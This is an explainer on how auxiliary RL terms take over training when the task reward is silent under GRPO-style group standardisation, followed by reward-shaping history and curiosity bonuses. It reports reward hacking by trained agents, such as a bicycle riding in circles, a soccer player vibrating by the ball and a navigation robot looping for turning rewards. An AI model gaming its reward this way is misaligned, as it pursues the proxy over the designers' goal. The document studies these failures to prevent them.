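# Auxiliary training terms that take over when the main reward goes silent

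## How a small term takes over when every answer scores zero

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, a program or another model scores the result, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models use it for mathematics, programming and multi-step agent work, where a program can often check the answer. The task reward is the score for doing what the designer wants, such as giving a correct final answer.

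Designers often optimise more than the task reward. They add smaller quantities, called auxiliary terms, that help or restrain learning, and they multiply each one by a coefficient, a number such as 0.01 that is supposed to keep the addition small next to the task. Five kinds recur:

- An entropy bonus favours a policy that keeps its choice of next word uncertain, so that it goes on trying alternatives.
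- A KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie) holds the model close to an earlier version of itself.
- A curiosity bonus adds reward for behaviour that is new, or whose outcome a predictor got wrong.
- A length penalty takes reward away from long answers.
- A format reward gives credit for the required layout, whatever the answer inside it.

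A coefficient keeps an auxiliary term's influence small only while the task reward also affects the update. When every answer the model tries gets the same score, usually zero, the task reward gives no direction, and the auxiliary terms alone determine what the model learns from that prompt. The strength of their effect depends on where they enter the calculation, and in one very common arrangement it does not depend on the coefficient at all.

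### From a score to an update

Researchers call the model under training the policy: for any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. Policy-gradient methods draw some answers from the policy, score them, and shift the parameters so that good answers become more probable and bad ones less. Good is relative here. A score of 0.5 is a success on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0.1 and a failure where it usually gets 0.9. The algorithm therefore works with the advantage, which is how much better an answer scored than some baseline. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, give the rule in one line:

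$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $R$ the reward, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $A$ the advantage. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. A positive advantage moves them in that direction, a negative one moves them in the opposite direction, and an advantage of zero does not change them.

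The baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older standard method, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without that network. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. If answer $i$ gets reward $r_i$, its advantage is

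$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt than other methods, because the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the other answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt.

Group standardisation subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The division puts every prompt on the same scale, whether its rewards run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten group-based methods in a common notation. A few of these descendants of GRPO, including Dr. GRPO, leave out the division and use a mean-only advantage.

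The advantages then go into the full objective, which training maximises:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

The first sum runs over the $G$ answers in the group, and the second runs over the $L_i$ tokens (words or pieces of words) in answer $i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new policy's probability for a token divided by the probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1. The last term is a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, which *DeepSeekMath* set to 0.04.

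Earlier work with PPO subtracted that penalty from the reward at each token. *DeepSeekMath* moved it directly into the loss (the quantity that training minimises, here $-J$) to avoid complicating the advantage calculation. An auxiliary term can therefore go in the reward or in the loss, and the choice determines whether it passes through the advantage calculation. Format rewards and length penalties usually go in the reward, so they pass through it. Entropy bonuses usually go in the loss, like the KL penalty in the formula above, and bypass it.

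### How often the task reward is silent

Suppose the task reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all $G$ answers to a prompt are wrong. Every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of the advantage is zero for every answer, and the standard deviation is zero too. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula is then strictly undefined. Standard implementations set the advantage to zero. The same happens when all the answers are correct. A prompt is silent when all its sampled answers receive the same task reward. A silent prompt is all-fail if the answers are all wrong and all-pass if they are all correct.

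If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$ and draws its answers independently, all $G$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. At $p = 0.05$ and $G = 8$ that is 66%. At $p = 0.01$ it is 92%. Larger groups help, though slowly on the hardest prompts:

| Chance that one answer is correct | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
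| 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.10 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 24% | 6% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

*I-SDPO* (2026) gives the same values for groups of 16 answers at success rates of 0.1 and 0.3, and notes how quickly all-fail groups become rarer as the model improves. Groups in which every answer passes also get no gradient from the main reward. They occur with probability $p^G$, so the total probability of a group with no such gradient is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses this to find the success rate below which most groups carry no gradient from the main reward. That threshold is about 8% with eight answers per group and about 16% with four.

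Measured rates of groups without gradient are high. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, answer each of 37,970 mathematics prompts eight times before any training. The model got all eight answers wrong or all eight right on 51.4% of the prompts. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* reports that 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point of training. *Selective Rollout* (2026) found that the rate fluctuated between 10% and 90% from one iteration to the next in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores that researchers use to train agents. The rate averaged 42% and drifted slowly downward.

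A model's average success rate can understate how often groups are silent, meaning that all their answers get the same score. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 800 groups of four answers, logged while training the larger Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Of these groups, 54.75% were all-fail and 14.50% all-pass, so 69.25% were silent. The model's average success rate before training was about 0.25, for which the formula predicts only 32%. The gap arises because prompts vary in difficulty. Suppose a model never solves one prompt and solves another half the time. Its average success rate is 0.25, but the first prompt is always silent and the second is silent 12.5% of the time, for an average of 56%. The paper proves that, because the formula is convex in $p$, variation in difficulty can only raise the true rate above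 the one the average implies.

The paper's most extreme figure needs some caution. For groups of two, it reports 90% silence against a predicted 56%, based on success rates of exactly 0 on 57.5% of prompts and exactly 1 on 22.5%. Those numbers add up only if the success rate on every remaining prompt is one half, as it would be if each rate were estimated from just two answers. In that case, some of the "never solved" prompts were solvable but happened to get two wrong answers, and the better figure is the 80% from a direct count, which is still far above 56%. Another result in the paper also suggests that some of these prompts were solvable. With groups of four, standardised training raised test accuracy only from 25.5% to 28.4%, but with groups of eight it reached 81.7%. That would be hard to explain if more than half the prompts had really been out of reach.

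The main reward also goes silent partly because of the baseline. When Nie and colleagues replaced the group mean with a fixed reference, so that every wrong answer got −1 and every right answer got +1 regardless of the other answers in the group, groups of four reached 73.8%. Most methods in use keep the group mean, so they still have silent prompts.

### When the small term is part of the reward

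If the task reward were the only term, a silent prompt would waste computation and do no further harm. An auxiliary term changes that. Take an all-fail group in which answer $i$ receives zero for the task plus $\lambda s_i$, where $s_i$ is its auxiliary score (for layout, brevity, novelty or anything else) and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. The group's mean reward is $\lambda\bar{s}$ and its standard deviation is $\lambda\sigma_s$, so

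$$A_i = \frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar{s}}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

The coefficient has cancelled. Four wrong answers with auxiliary scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 make this concrete:

| Case | Score 0.2 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All wrong, standardised, coefficient 0.1 | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| All wrong, standardised, coefficient 0.001 | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
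| All wrong, mean-only, coefficient 0.1 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| All wrong, mean-only, coefficient 0.001 | −0.0003 | −0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Last two correct, standardised, coefficient 0.1 | −1.02 | −0.98 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

At a coefficient of 0.1 the rewards are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.022. At 0.001 the rewards, mean and standard deviation are all a hundred times smaller, so dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages. (These figures use the population standard deviation. Some implementations use the sample version, which gives ±1.16 and ±0.39 at both coefficients.) Advantages that only subtract the mean do shrink with the coefficient, as a designer would expect.

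The problem is easy to miss because the auxiliary term has little influence when some answers are correct. In the bottom row of the table, the last two answers are correct and the rewards become 0.02, 0.04, 1.06 and 1.08. The task reward now accounts for nearly all of the spread, the standard deviation rises to 0.52, and the normalized gap between the two wrong answers falls from about 0.89 to 0.04. The auxiliary term acts as a mild preference among equally correct answers, as intended. A designer who tunes the coefficient on problems of middling difficulty will see sensible behaviour, but the same setting will act more than twenty times as strongly between two wrong answers on a problem that the model cannot solve.

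Group standardisation also makes the squares of a group's advantages add up to $G$ whenever its rewards differ. An all-fail group whose rewards differ by a thousandth of a point therefore carries as much weight in the update as a group split evenly between right and wrong. At $p = 0.05$ with eight answers, about two thirds of the groups are all-fail, and if a reward-side term varies within them, it determines most of the total update weight. When the term's coefficient is exactly zero, the advantages in an all-fail group are all zero, but almost any positive coefficient brings them to full size.

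"Almost" refers to a small constant, often one millionth, that implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. In the example above, with a coefficient of 0.001, the constant lowers the largest advantage only from 1.342 to 1.336. With a coefficient of one millionth, the largest advantage would fall to about 0.25. Reducing the coefficient does eventually shrink the advantages, but only at values far below those designers normally consider.

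*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) states as a proposition that the auxiliary coefficient cancels out of the advantage in all-fail groups, provided the auxiliary term supplies most of the variation within the group. Training runs across a tenfold range of coefficients supported this. Wang's agents also received a small penalty for invalid actions. Where that penalty varied more than the auxiliary reward, the advantage would follow the penalty instead, and would again not depend on the auxiliary coefficient. The coefficient matters only when the two spreads are of similar size. In an all-fail group, then, coefficients can still set the balance among auxiliary terms, but not between those terms and the task, because the task reward no longer affects the advantage.

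*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) separately derives the same cancellation for a length penalty. It considers two wrong answers of different lengths and shows that the slope of the penalty disappears from the advantage. The proof then incorrectly concludes that the advantage grows without limit as the two lengths converge. With two answers, the standard deviation is half the gap between their rewards, so the advantages are +1 and −1 however small the gap. This is still a problem, because a wrong answer one token shorter than the other gets the same reinforcement as a correct answer paired with an incorrect one.

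The same algebra applies when every answer in a group is correct, because a shared task reward of 1 cancels just as a shared 0 does. In that case, the designer may want the model to prefer shorter or tidier answers. But when every answer is wrong, the same preference trains the model to give short or tidy wrong answers, and the group contains no correct answer to counteract it.

### When the small term is part of the loss

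A term added to the loss is not divided by the group's standard deviation, so its coefficient does not cancel. It gains influence through averaging instead. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe this effect in their own training recipe in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. Groups with zero advantage add nothing to the policy loss but can still influence the KL or entropy loss, whose relative weight therefore rises. They considered this a possible source of instability and filtered such groups out of the batch.

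The size of the increase is easy to work out. Suppose the loss is an average over all tokens in the batch, all answers are equally long, and a fraction $f$ of them belongs to silent prompts. Write $g_{\text{task}}$ for the average task gradient per token on the prompts that are not silent, and $g_{\text{aux}}$ for the average gradient of the auxiliary term over all tokens. The total is

$$(1-f)\,g_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, g_{\text{aux}} = (1-f)\left(g_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{1-f}\, g_{\text{aux}}\right)$$

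The factor outside the bracket changes only the length of the step. Inside the bracket, the auxiliary coefficient effectively grows from $\lambda$ to $\lambda/(1-f)$. It doubles when half the answers belong to silent prompts, and at $f = 0.8$ it is five times its nominal value. The 69.25% that Nie and colleagues logged would multiply a loss-side coefficient by 3.3. In a run like the one in *Selective Rollout*, where the silent share ranged from 10% to 90%, the effective value of a fixed coefficient would have varied between 1.1 and 10 times its setting.

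The assumption of equal length matters when a loss averages over all tokens. If half the prompts are silent and their answers are twice as long as the others, those answers contain two thirds of the tokens, and the coefficient triples instead of doubling. The original GRPO objective averages within each answer before averaging across answers, so every answer has the same weight and $f$ is the share of answers on silent prompts.

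The formula also describes an average over the batch. On a single silent prompt there is no task gradient, so the loss-side term is the entire update. Whether that does damage depends on the term. A KL penalty has nothing to correct while the policy matches its reference model, and it pulls the policy back once the two have drifted apart, so on silent prompts it mostly undoes change. An entropy bonus keeps flattening the policy's choices until they are completely random, unless a task gradient opposes it.

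Unlike in the reward-side case, halving the coefficient here halves the term's push. But the right coefficient is hard to choose because it depends on $f$, which changes with the data and the model's skill.

### When the optimiser rescales the gradient

The gradient is not yet the update. An optimiser turns one into the other, and the usual choice for language models is Adam or its close variant AdamW. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed the method to keep two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. The step is the learning rate times the average gradient, divided by the square root of the average square:

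$$\Delta_t = \eta \cdot \frac{\hat{m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_t}}$$

Multiplying every gradient by $c$ multiplies $\hat{m}_t$ by $c$ and $\hat{v}_t$ by $c^2$. The update divides $\hat{m}_t$ by $\sqrt{\hat{v}_t}$, so $c$ cancels. Kingma and Ba present this as an advantage because it makes the learning rate easier to choose. Fontana and colleagues extend the argument to GRPO-style training with AdamW, proving that multiplying all rewards by a common factor leaves the course of training unchanged if the loss contains no regularisation term such as a KL penalty.

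When whole batches are silent, the only gradient comes from the auxiliary term, and the term's coefficient multiplies all of it. Once the running averages contain nothing else, the coefficient acts as $c$ and cancels out. This can happen to a loss-side term, and it can also happen under mean-only advantages, which otherwise protect against the problem by keeping small terms small. This is an inference from the algebra in these two papers, neither of which tested it on silent batches.

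The cancellation holds only when gradients are well above the small constant that Adam, too, adds to its denominator. Fontana and colleagues report a default of $10^{-8}$ in PyTorch, a widely used software library, and values as large as $10^{-5}$ in some reinforcement-learning code, where a weak auxiliary gradient could fall below the constant and stay weak. The auxiliary term also has to compete with a task gradient if even one prompt in the batch is informative, so completely silent batches are common only when batches are small. The run that Nie and colleagues logged used four groups per step. If 69.25% of groups are silent, independently of one another, about 23% of such steps have no task gradient. With 32 groups per step, the figure is below one in 100,000.

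Adam's running averages also carry over from earlier steps. With the default settings of Kingma and Ba, the average of squared gradients keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step. After a long stretch of ordinary training, 200 consecutive silent steps would remove only 18% of the task gradients' contribution to that average, and the denominator of the update, which is its square root, would shrink by about 10%. A small coefficient would still mean a small step throughout that time. A run that begins on problems far too hard for the model has no earlier task gradients in its averages. They start at zero, and Adam corrects for this, so if the early batches are all silent, the auxiliary term sets both the direction and the scale of the update from the first step.

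## Shaping rewards that paid for the wrong behaviour, 1998–1999

Researchers faced silent task rewards long before anyone trained language models this way. In the 1990s they worked with simulated vehicles and robots that were rewarded only for completing a task, which an untrained agent almost never did. They turned to shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology, and gave the learner small extra rewards for behaviour that seemed to lead towards the goal. A shaping reward is a reward-side auxiliary term. People still cite two early attempts that went wrong, and both appear in the paper that established which shaping rewards are safe.

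### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Randløv (1998) describes the balancing stage in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each step the agent received the bicycle's tilt, how fast the tilt was changing, and the position and speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. Its only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell. In the first 151 rides of one run, it never got further than 7 metres. Across 40 agents, it took an average of about 500 falls to learn to stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

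Randløv partly blames this sparse feedback for the slow learning. The feedback always gave the rider something to learn from, though, because every early ride ended in a fall and some rides lasted longer than others. The reward for reaching the goal was much harder to learn from. The goal was 1,000 metres from the start, and a rider that falls within 7 metres will not get there by chance. This reward was therefore almost always zero, so Randløv and Alstrøm added another for riding towards the goal.

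In the first experiments, the agent received a bonus for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It therefore rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point and collected the bonus on each lap. Circling was also easy, since a bicycle is very stable on a circle of the right size.

As a rough calculation, suppose the bonus was proportional to the metres gained. A circle of radius $r$ brings the agent $2r$ closer to the goal and then $2r$ farther away, so each lap earns the bonus for 40 to 100 metres of progress. After 10 to 25 laps, the agent has earned as much bonus as it would have by riding straight to the goal, and it can keep circling to earn more.

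Randløv and Alstrøm report that they eventually solved the combined problem. But Cook (2004) writes in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* that an earlier reinforcement-learning approach, apparently theirs, needed 1,700 practice rides and still could not ride in a straight line.

### The soccer player that vibrated

In the second case, *Evolving Team Darwin United*, David Andre and Astro Teller wanted a team for the RoboCup simulated soccer competition that owed little to human design. They used genetic programming, which breeds programs by keeping and recombining those that perform best, and started from the simulator's basic percepts and actions. Other researchers had called it futile to learn intelligent play from such primitives. The task is to score goals, and a program that combines basic movements more or less at random hardly ever does.

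*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reports that a player given an extra reward for touching the ball learned to run to the ball and vibrate next to it, touching it as often as possible. The extra reward seems sensible because a player has to reach the ball before it can do anything useful with it.

In both cases the agent could return to an earlier situation without penalty and earn the bonus again. Ng and colleagues asked which bonuses prevent this.

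### A bonus that pays nothing for going round

Their setting is a Markov decision process, a model of a task in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

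The designer now picks any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, called its potential. Closeness to the goal is a typical choice. The shaping reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains the potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Adding $F$ to the task reward provably leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, however badly $\Phi$ is chosen.

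To prove it, add up the bonus along any path $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate state's potential appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two cancel. If the task goes on forever, $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero, and the first term disappears as long as the potentials are bounded. If the task ends, the designer removes that term by setting the potential of every terminal state to zero. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and their ranking does not change.

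A three-state loop shows the difference between an ordinary bonus and a potential-based one. The agent moves from state A to B and then to C, with each state closer to a goal. From C it can either enter the goal, which gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode, or return to A. The ordinary bonus adds 0.2 for moving from A to B and 0.2 for moving from B to C. The potential-based bonus uses potentials of 0 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.4 for C and 0 for the goal. The discount factor is 0.9.

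| Move or plan | Ordinary bonus | Potential-based bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| B to C | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| C back to A | 0 | −0.40 |
| C to the goal, without the task reward | 0 | −0.40 |
| One full lap, discounted | 0.38 | 0 |
| Circling forever from A | 1.40 | 0 |
| Going straight to the goal, with the task reward | 1.19 | 0.81 |

With the ordinary bonus, circling yields a higher return than finishing, so an optimal agent will never enter the goal. With the potential-based bonus, a lap yields nothing and finishing yields 0.81, the same as with no bonus.

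A smaller ordinary bonus would also have worked here, because finishing is the better plan when the bonus is below about 0.16 per move. But that threshold depends on the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.99, future laps count for much more, and the bonus has to stay below about 0.015. Choosing a safe coefficient therefore requires knowing how much reward an agent could collect from the best available loop, and a designer who knew that would probably have removed the loop.

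Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any bonus that lacks the potential form makes a worse policy optimal in some tasks. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular task.

The same mistake has occurred since the theorem was published. *OVRL-V2* (2023) describes a simulated robot that has to find the place shown in a photograph. Part of its reward, taken from earlier work, rewarded getting closer to the goal and penalised moving away. This part is a potential difference, so it sums to zero around any loop. Another part rewarded turning towards the goal and penalised turning away, but only within a certain radius of it. The robot learned to enter the radius facing away from the goal, turn towards it for the reward, leave, turn back outside the radius without a penalty, and enter again. A potential would remove the gain from this loop if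 it gave every position outside the radius the same value as facing directly away from the goal inside it. The robot would then lose the reward for turning when it left the radius.

### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee covers which policies are best in the end, but not how quickly a learner finds one or what it does in the meantime. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that researchers had shown faster learning in experiments but had done little analysis of which shaping rewards speed learning up and which delay it. They explain the difference using the reward horizon, roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback on the first of them. They give a simple algorithm whose learning time grows exponentially with this horizon but does not depend on the total number of states. Good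 shaping shortens the horizon, in the best case to one, where the reward from a single move is enough to pick the right action.

Many algorithms store a Q-value for each state and action, an estimate of the return that follows from taking that action there. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner receiving a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with the potentials added to its initial Q-values. The bonus therefore acts as a first guess about which states are good, and a bad guess slows learning only until experience corrects it, while a good one speeds it up.

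That correction has to come from the task reward. If no attempt ever succeeds, every policy the agent has tried has a task return of zero, so preserving their ranking leaves them tied. The theorem rules out a bonus that makes circling better than arriving, but it does not help an agent that has never arrived learn that arriving is worth anything.

The same algebra applies to policy-gradient methods. The bonus changes the expected return only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which does not depend on the policy's parameters, so the exact gradient is the same with and without it. Suppose a GRPO-style method summed an undiscounted potential-based bonus over each answer, with zero potential at the end. Every answer to a prompt would receive the same extra amount, and subtracting the group mean would remove it. A group in which every answer failed would still provide no training signal, so the bonus would do no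 harm there but would not give the direction it was added to provide.

All of this depends on conditions that are easy to break. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites Grześ (2017) for the requirement that terminal states have zero potential when episodes are finite. Otherwise, the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ rewards the agent for where it stops. For example, a bicycle that falls over next to the goal keeps a bonus for having got close.

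The discount used to compute the bonus must also match the one used to add up the rewards. Subtracting 1 from each potential in the loop above gives A, B and C potentials of −1, −0.8 and −0.6. With a discount of 0.9 in both places, circling forever from A brings a total bonus of 1, which is $-\Phi(A)$ and the same for every policy. But if the designer computes the bonus with $\gamma = 0.9$ and then adds up the rewards without discounting, the three moves give 0.28, 0.26 and −0.30. Each lap then adds 0.24, so circling is rewarded again even though the formula looks correct.

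### Potentials that change

Designers often want to adjust the potential, because they know little about the task at the start, or to learn it from data. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the theorem to potentials that vary with time. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) gives their bonus as

$$F(s,t,s',t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the agent reaches the two states. The sum still telescopes, because the agent pays on leaving a state exactly what it earned on arriving. If the designer instead updates the potential between steps and uses the newest version for both terms, the two amounts differ, and the differences add up along the path.

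Papers differ on how far the extension reaches. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* treats it as allowing a potential to be improved throughout training without biasing the agent. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reads it more narrowly, requiring fixed task rewards and transition rules, and either bounded potentials in an endless task or a terminal potential that does not depend on the last action. On this reading, the result also applies to an enlarged process whose state includes the time. If the potential depends on the learner's value estimates, stored experience or current policy, the state must include those too, and a guarantee for that larger process does not carry over to the original task.

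The narrower reading seems right, although the practical risk depends on the algorithm. If the potential depends on the policy $\pi$, the shaped return is the task return minus $\Phi_\pi(s_0)$, which is no longer the same for every policy. A method that compares whole policies by their total score, as genetic programming does, would therefore favour a policy that lowers its own starting potential. A policy-gradient step that treats the rewards as fixed numbers would not have this bias, because it works with one potential at a time, provided that the bonus telescopes. That condition matters because in Wang's 2026 experiment, a reward that looked potential-based still caused collapse.

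*A Variance Minimization Approach to Temporal-Difference Learning* (2024) notes that Q-values may fail to converge if the potential keeps changing. This can happen even when the potential preserves the ranking of policies.

If the potential depends on the action, the bonus shifts each action's Q-value by a different amount, so the action with the highest shaped value may be the wrong one. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent must correct for this by adding the potential back before choosing. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lets the potential depend on the whole history of visited states, and the original proof still holds because the potential does not depend on the current action.

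Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) tried to make any bonus safe by learning a potential over states, actions and time that reproduces whatever extra reward the designer had in mind. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the optimal policy. Their replacement, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, reduces the shaping reward to zero by the end of training, so the task reward alone determines which policy is optimal. But if the task reward still provides no signal when the bonus runs out, nothing moves the agent away from the behaviour it learned from the bonus.

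## Curiosity bonuses, from video games to language models

A designer has to know where the goal is to give a bonus for riding towards it. In many video games, nobody can easily say which early moves lead to points, so researchers turned to curiosity bonuses, which don't require that knowledge. These bonuses are also called intrinsic rewards, because the agent's own learning generates them.

The standard test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses a series of rooms, collecting keys and avoiding traps. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). Burda, Edwards and colleagues add in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play. Their training runs lasted about half a billion steps, in which random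 play would have earned about a thousand rewards. Because almost every stretch of play earns no reward, an agent that learns from the score alone makes slow progress.

When a task has few distinct states, the agent can count its visits to each state $s$ and receive a bonus such as $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, where $n(s)$ is that count. This does not work directly on video games, because almost every screen differs in some detail from every earlier one, so almost every count would be one. Researchers needed a measure of novelty that treats similar screens alike.

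### Novelty as prediction error

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used the error of a model that predicts what will happen next. One network turns the current screen $s_t$ into a list of features $\phi(s_t)$. A second network takes these features and the agent's action, and predicts the features of the next screen, written $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$. The bonus is the squared error, multiplied by a scaling factor $\eta$:

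$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

The agent maximises the sum of this bonus and the game score. As the prediction network trains on more observations of a place, its errors there shrink, and so does the bonus.

The features matter because some things never become predictable. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. A model that predicts raw pixels would always get the leaves wrong, so the agent would keep watching them. The researchers therefore trained the features to identify which action the agent had taken between two consecutive screens. Leaves do not help with that task, so the training does not push the features to represent them.

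Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, avoids predicting the future at all. It starts with a network $f$ whose weights are random and never change. A second network $\hat f$, with parameters $\theta$, learns to reproduce the output of $f$ on the screens the agent visits. The bonus for a screen $x$ is the remaining error:

$$r^i(x) = \big\lVert \hat f(x;\theta) - f(x) \big\rVert^2$$

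The output of $f$ serves only as a target for $\hat f$ to learn. Because $\hat f$ predicts this target more accurately on screens that resemble those it has trained on, a large error indicates an unfamiliar screen.

Neither formula is a difference of potentials, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. A novelty bonus still gives some protection because it shrinks each time the agent repeats a loop, whereas the bicycle in the 1998 experiment could earn the same bonus on every lap. This protection lasts only as long as repetition makes the loop predictable.

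The raw errors vary greatly in size between games and during training, so Burda and colleagues divided the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its discounted sum. This lets one coefficient work across games. It also counteracts the fading of the bonus, to the extent that the running estimate falls with the errors.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the RND agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. An agent trained on the RND bonus without access to the score regularly found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level.

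A curiosity bonus can be a good guide when the task gives no reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments. With Pathak's features, these agents scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. The researchers suggest this is because designers build games so that progress brings new sights. In Breakout, for example, hitting more bricks leaves a more complicated pattern, while losing the last life brings back the familiar starting wall. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, more novelty did not mean more points, and a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

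### The noisy television

The standard objection to rewarding prediction error is a thought experiment in which the agent finds a television showing random noise. Each new frame is unpredictable however long the agent watches, so the bonus never fades. Schmidhuber had encountered this problem by 1991, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts, and proposed rewarding the reduction in error over time instead of the error itself. Noise would then give no reward, because predictions of it never improve. But both Pathak and colleagues and the RND paper judged that measuring improvement took too much computation at the scale they needed.

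The *Large-Scale Study* carried out the thought experiment in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forwards, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and everything else gave 0. An agent trained only on this reward did not find the goal in any trial. With a curiosity bonus added, the agent usually learned to reach it every time.

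The experimenters then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning, both with Pathak's features and with the features of a random network. With enough training, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

Pathak's features were supposed to leave out irrelevant noise, but this noise was a consequence of the agent's own action. To recognise from two screens that the agent has just changed the channel, a network has to represent what is on the television. Even a perfect model of the maze cannot predict the next channel, so its expected error there stays as large as the randomness itself. (Wang's 2026 experiment used the reverse incentive, a reward for predicting correctly.)

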